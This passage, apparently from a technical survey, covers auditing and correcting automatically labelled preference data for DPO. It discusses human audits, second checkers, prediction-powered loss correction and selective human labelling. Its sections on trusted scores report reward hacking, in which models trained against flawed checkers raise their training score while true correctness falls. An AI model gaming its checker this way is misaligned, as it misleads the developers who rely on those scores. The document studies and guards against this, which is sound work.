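People read a random sample of the pairs, at most one per prompt, without seeing which response the label favours. They mark each response as right or wrong instead of picking a winner, because a forced choice would hide ties. Comparing their marks with the labels shows which pairs have correct labels, which are ties and which have reversed labels.

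The sample should include known numbers of pairs from hard, middling and easy prompts, because ties between wrong answers come mostly from hard prompts and ties between right answers mostly from easy ones. If readers find 12 faulty pairs in 200, the estimated fault rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 10 per cent. If 40 of those pairs came from hard prompts and 5 of the 40 were faulty, the estimate for hard prompts is 12.5 per cent, but the interval is wider, at about 5 to 26 per cent. A developer worried about hard prompts therefore has to read more pairs from them, then weight each group by its share of the dataset to estimate the overall rate.

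A sample of this size measures ties much better than flips. If one pair in 200 is flipped, as in the earlier calculation for a success rate of 50 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample will contain no flipped pairs. If the readers find none, the true share of flipped pairs could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. If they find one, they should read the other pairs from the same prompt, since a wrong answer key can flip them all.

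Readers' mistakes matter most when faults are rare. If readers call 3 per cent of correct pairs faulty and miss a fifth of the faulty ones, an observed fault rate of 6 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 4 per cent. The set fails the audit if the upper end of the interval is higher than the developer can accept, or if one group of prompts has far more faults than the rest.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller check, in which users see fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs, all from the part of the dataset where a language model's labels look most reliable. Low agreement between the users and the model on these pairs suggests that the model has misunderstood the task. The check could catch badly worded instructions, but it cannot estimate the dataset's error rate because it leaves out the pairs with more doubtful labels.

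### Predicting the label from surface features

The next test is whether a simple classifier can identify the chosen response without using its content. Curci and colleagues recorded eleven formatting features of each response, such as bold type and hash signs, and trained a logistic regression to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. They tested the classifier on each fifth of the data after training it on the other four, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same fifth. A checker's pairs need this grouping because one accepted response can appear in ten pairs, and the classifier could otherwise recognise it from training.

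Curci and colleagues left out length, which they had measured separately. A developer with a checker should include length and record whether each response is complete. Running the test separately on each subject helps, since opposite patterns in mathematics and code can cancel out.

If the features contain no information about the label, accuracy will be close to one half. With 2,000 held-out pairs, chance would rarely take it above 53 per cent, so a clearly higher figure is a warning. It does not prove that the labels are wrong, because a feature can predict the label through its link with quality. For example, if 80 per cent of right solutions state their units and 40 per cent of wrong ones do, then by the spurious-feature formula, stating units predicts a perfect checker's label 70 per cent of the time. Similarly, Curci and colleagues point out that if stronger models happen to write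 longer answers, drawing responses from more models will not remove the correlation.

They also argue that a marker the task requires should appear in both responses and so not predict which one is preferred. That may hold when two competent generators write the responses, but a checker that rejects responses without the marker makes it predictive.

The audit could separate these cases, though these studies did not try it. When both answers in a tied pair are right, correctness cannot explain the label. If the classifier still picks the accepted response much more than half the time, the checker's labels probably depend on the form of the answer, as the matcher's did with "30 per cent". A sample of 200 will rarely contain enough of these pairs, but people can find more by reading rejected answers to easy prompts.

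### Scoring the responses again

A second checker then scores the same responses, both accepted and refused, because rechecking only the refused ones would miss the false positives. The main difficulty is finding a checker that makes different mistakes from the first. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, a 2026 study of how to choose among judges, warns that judges with different models or prompts can be near copies of each other.

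The audit can show whether two checkers share mistakes. Suppose people find that the first checker misjudges 7.5 per cent of responses, but the two checkers disagree on only 3 per cent. Whenever the first checker is wrong, the second either disagrees with it or makes the same mistake, so they share mistakes on at least 4.5 per cent of responses. If the checkers disagree on more than 7.5 per cent, they may still share some mistakes, and the developer can count how many of the faulty pairs found in the audit the second checker would have caught.

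Another option is to compare several checkers before choosing one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with a Qwen model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92 per cent.

For search branches, the developer can generate new rollouts from the two steps in each pair. If the steps are equally good and their original scores differed only by luck, the new rollouts will show no gap on average. If the gap shrinks a lot across the dataset, many of the pairs are probably ties.

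### Following a trusted score during training

A clean set of pairs can still train a worse model, and in repeated rounds the model may learn to exploit the checker. The developer therefore needs a *trusted score* that training does not use, such as one from human verdicts or a much stronger checker on held-out prompts. If the training score keeps rising while the trusted score falls, the developer should stop training and return to the best earlier checkpoint.

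The checker's own verdicts cannot replace the trusted score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the same record of verdicts can be consistent with different changes in true correctness during training. In its experiments, the acceptance rate rose whether hacks were common or rare in the initial model, but true correctness fell from the start when they were common and rose throughout when they were rare.

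*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning against a flawed checker, the training score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. That fall is small for a test of 96 items, but training on the true reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, well above the result with the flawed checker. Monitoring length would not have revealed the problem, because the responses stayed at a normal length while the number of citations in them moved outside the range of the other runs.

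In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a trusted score also fell when GPT-4o-mini was the checker. The score on HealthBench, an independent test, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger checker, the score was still rising at the end of the run, but the reference panel rejected some improvements that even this checker had credited.

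Both studies used reinforcement learning. The early peaks that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found are a similar reason to test several checkpoints when using DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

A trusted score needs many prompts. At a success rate of about 70 per cent, a developer needs roughly 1,400 independent prompts per checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 5 points, or fewer when comparing the same prompts each time. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to save on a strong judge when monitoring a system. A cheap judge scores everything, and the strong judge scores item $i$ with probability

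$$\pi_i = \pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,\min\!\left(\frac{W_{i-1}}{T},\,1\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the minimum rate, $W_{i-1}$ is the evidence of a change so far (never below zero), and $T$ is the alarm level. With a minimum of 5 per cent, the rate rises to 52.5 per cent when the evidence is halfway to the alarm level. The rate depends on past evidence rather than the cheap judge's score for the item, because the cheap judge may not detect the change. At the paper's prices, using the strong judge on a tenth of the items costs 22.5 per cent as much as using it on all of them.

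### Correcting the loss with human labels

If the audit finds a systematic bias, a small set of human labels can correct the training loss. Suppose a program has labelled $N$ pairs, and people also label $n$ of them, chosen at random. Write $\ell_i(\hat z_i)$ for the DPO loss of pair $i$ under its automatic label and $\ell_i(z_i)$ for its loss under the human one. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell_j(z_j) - \ell_j(\hat z_j)\big]$$

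The first average uses all the pairs but has the automatic labels' bias. The second estimates how much the loss would change if people had labelled every pair. Both averages contain the loss on automatic labels, with opposite signs, so these terms cancel in expectation and leave the loss on human labels. This holds however bad the automatic labels are. The idea comes from *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

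For DPO, the correction is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the response that the person chose. The correction is then

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$$

Suppose that an LLM judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 70 per cent of the time, and people prefer it 50 per cent of the time. If the model learns only about length from these pairs, plain DPO settles at a margin $m$ of 0.85, where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$. The correction adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels to 0.7, which gives 0.7 + (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.5 and a margin of zero.

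The term $-m$ pushes the model towards the human choice equally hard at every margin. If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, a disputed pair's total contribution to the loss is proportional to $\ell(m) - 3m$, which has no lower bound. A model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore keep widening the margin, as it does under the robust loss.

### Experiments with the corrected loss

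Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this loss on language models in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. In their main experiments they flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset at random, then restored the original labels on a randomly chosen fifth of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model supplied the automatic labels, and a 30-billion-parameter one supplied labels in place of people and judged the results. The two models agreed on 62 per cent of pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent, at a low sampling temperature for the last three rows.

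| Task | Before DPO | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected loss | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The corrected loss recovered most of the performance lost to the bad labels. But random flips are noise rather than bias, and a robust loss can also reduce their effect. Only the last row tests the kind of error the method is meant for. The "true" labels came from GPT-4o-mini for the film reviews, and from human comparisons for the summaries and the first dialogue row.

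A more important gap is that Xia and colleagues did not train a model on the restored fifth alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, published in January 2026, gives a variance formula that shows why this matters in a simpler task, estimating how often people prefer one kind of response. If they prefer it half the time, $n$ human labels give a variance of $0.25/n$. With many automatic labels and no average bias, the corrected estimate has a variance of about $d/n$, where $d$ is the share of pairs on which the human and automatic labels disagree. The correction therefore helps only if they disagree on less than a quarter of the pairs. With 40 per cent disagreement, the human labels alone would do better. Training a language model is more complicated, but the calculation is a strong reason to run the missing comparison.

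Giving the automatic labels less weight reduces the problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies them by a constant $\lambda$ in both averages, which leaves the estimate unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. With the best value of $\lambda$, automatic labels that disagree with the human labels 40 per cent of the time still reduce the variance by 4 per cent, and those that disagree 10 per cent of the time reduce it by 64 per cent. If the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same human labels, the automatic labels can still make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues prove in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that, for normally distributed data, automatic labels help only if their correlation with the human labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or about 0.07 for $n = 200$ human labels.

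The image study, *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), does include the missing comparison. It trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images. People had labelled a quarter of the pairs, and a Qwen vision model labelled the rest. The model agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. The scores below come from PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference.

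| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a quarter of the pairs, no others | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Human and automatic labels, plain DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| Human and automatic labels, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| Human labels on all pairs | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Training with the corrected loss roughly matched training on four times as many human labels, although all the differences were small. On a second dataset, the corrected loss did slightly worse than plain DPO on mixed labels for one model and slightly better for the other.

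One result suggests that the gain did not come only from information in the automatic labels. CLIP, an older vision model, agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels were close to random. Yet the corrected loss brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. Perhaps the extra weight on disputed pairs made training stronger. For SDXL, CLIP's labels gave 22.57, no better than the human labels alone, as one would expect from near-random labels.

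Pham and colleagues also kept about 1,200 human labels and added increasing numbers of automatic ones. Plain DPO scored 21.82 with 8,000 automatic labels and 21.69 with 98,000, while the corrected loss stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. However, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding automatic labels can make a corrected estimate worse when their quality varies between parts of the data.

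### What the correction assumes

The human-labelled pairs must resemble the automatic pairs. If different models wrote the responses in the human-labelled pairs, Xia and colleagues weight each of these pairs by how much more likely the models behind the automatic pairs were to write both responses than the models that did write them. These weights can become extreme for long responses, because a 5 per cent difference in probability per token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the pairs for human labelling at random from their own set.

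The automatic labels must also come from a model that has not learned from those human labels. If the model being trained supplies its own labels, it may learn to reproduce the human labels on the shared pairs. Pham and colleagues point out that the correction then shrinks towards zero, even if the automatic labels on the other pairs are still wrong.

Most importantly, both studies treat the human labels as correct. The correction moves the model towards people's choices wherever the two sources differ, even where the automatic label was right. If an automatic judge has no length bias and annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the corrected margin for length becomes log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the correction introduces a bias that the automatic labels did not have. The correction could similarly favour factual errors if hurried annotators prefer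 confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones.

Human labels are therefore most useful where people judge better than the checker. For final answers in mathematics, that may require careful annotators with plenty of time. The developer can test annotators by mixing in pairs whose correct order is known, including some where the worse response is longer or more assertive. If the annotators fail on those pairs, having more of them label the set will not help.

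### Sending only some pairs to people

People can also label the pairs that are hard for an automatic judge and leave the rest to the judge. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues use a reward model to find these pairs.

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs in a sample of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores both responses in every pair.
3. Where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the program reverses the label. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
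4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the automatic labels that look reliable. The cycle then repeats.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

People labelled roughly 9,700 (6 per cent) of the 161,000 pairs in hh-rlhf. Accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 per cent for the reward model. Most of the gain came from repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful automatic ones. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent with these two measures, but only to 75.8 per cent without them.

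The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Labels | hh-rlhf | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
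| "Human" labels for all pairs | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The advantage over random selection is encouraging, but some of the "human" labels had been changed. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label it contradicted, 25 per cent of them in hh-rlhf and 20 per cent in the summaries. DPO worked better on the altered labels (55.7 against 51.0 on hh-rlhf), so many of the reversals were probably right. Even so, the reversals may have made the labels easier to reproduce with a method that also relies on reward models.

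This kind of selection could also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favours headings, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the biased labels look reliable. People should therefore label some randomly chosen pairs, however confident the judge is.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a method for evaluating models that gives every comparison a known chance of human labelling, never below a set minimum. The corrected loss could use the same idea by weighting each human-labelled pair by the inverse of its chance of selection. A pair with a 5 per cent chance would count twenty times, and one with a 50 per cent chance would count twice. The statistics become harder if the chances depend on earlier human answers, because most methods of this kind assume that they do not, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human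 Feedback* (2026).

Doubtful pairs can also go to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a cheap judge model's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold, and sends the other pairs to GPT-6. Setting the threshold with 384 labelled pairs instead of 96 cut the median share sent to GPT-6 from 32 to 13 per cent, and the measured risk from 5.2 to 2.9 per cent. A few hundred human labels may therefore be worth collecting even when a model labels the rest.

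### Matching faults to tests and remedies

The remedies in the table improved results in at least one experiment, and "untested" means that none of the studies discussed here tried one.

| Fault | Test that reveals it | Remedy shown to work |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers refused, mostly on easy prompts | Human audit, second checker | Re-checks to correct the updates, in reinforcement learning (Cai and colleagues); untested for pairs |
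| Wrong answers accepted, mostly on hard prompts | Human audit, second checker | More tests per problem, for code (Jiao and colleagues) |
| Randomly flipped labels | Human audit, if the sample is large | Robust loss, in part (Luo and colleagues); corrected loss (Xia and colleagues) |
| Different authors for chosen and rejected responses | Surface-feature classifier | More generators, in part (Curci and colleagues) |
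| Systematic bias in an automatic judge | Human audit, surface-feature classifier | Corrected loss, with a stronger model in place of people (Xia and colleagues) and for images (Pham and colleagues) |
| Search steps that differ only by luck | New rollouts (untested) | Untested |
| A pattern that games the checker | Trusted score | A stronger checker, in reinforcement learning (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*); untested for DPO |
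| Over-optimisation on a fixed set | Trusted score at several checkpoints | IPO, in part (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues) |
| Bias that annotators share | Pairs with a known correct order | Corrected pairs, for length bias in reward models (Kim and colleagues); otherwise untested |
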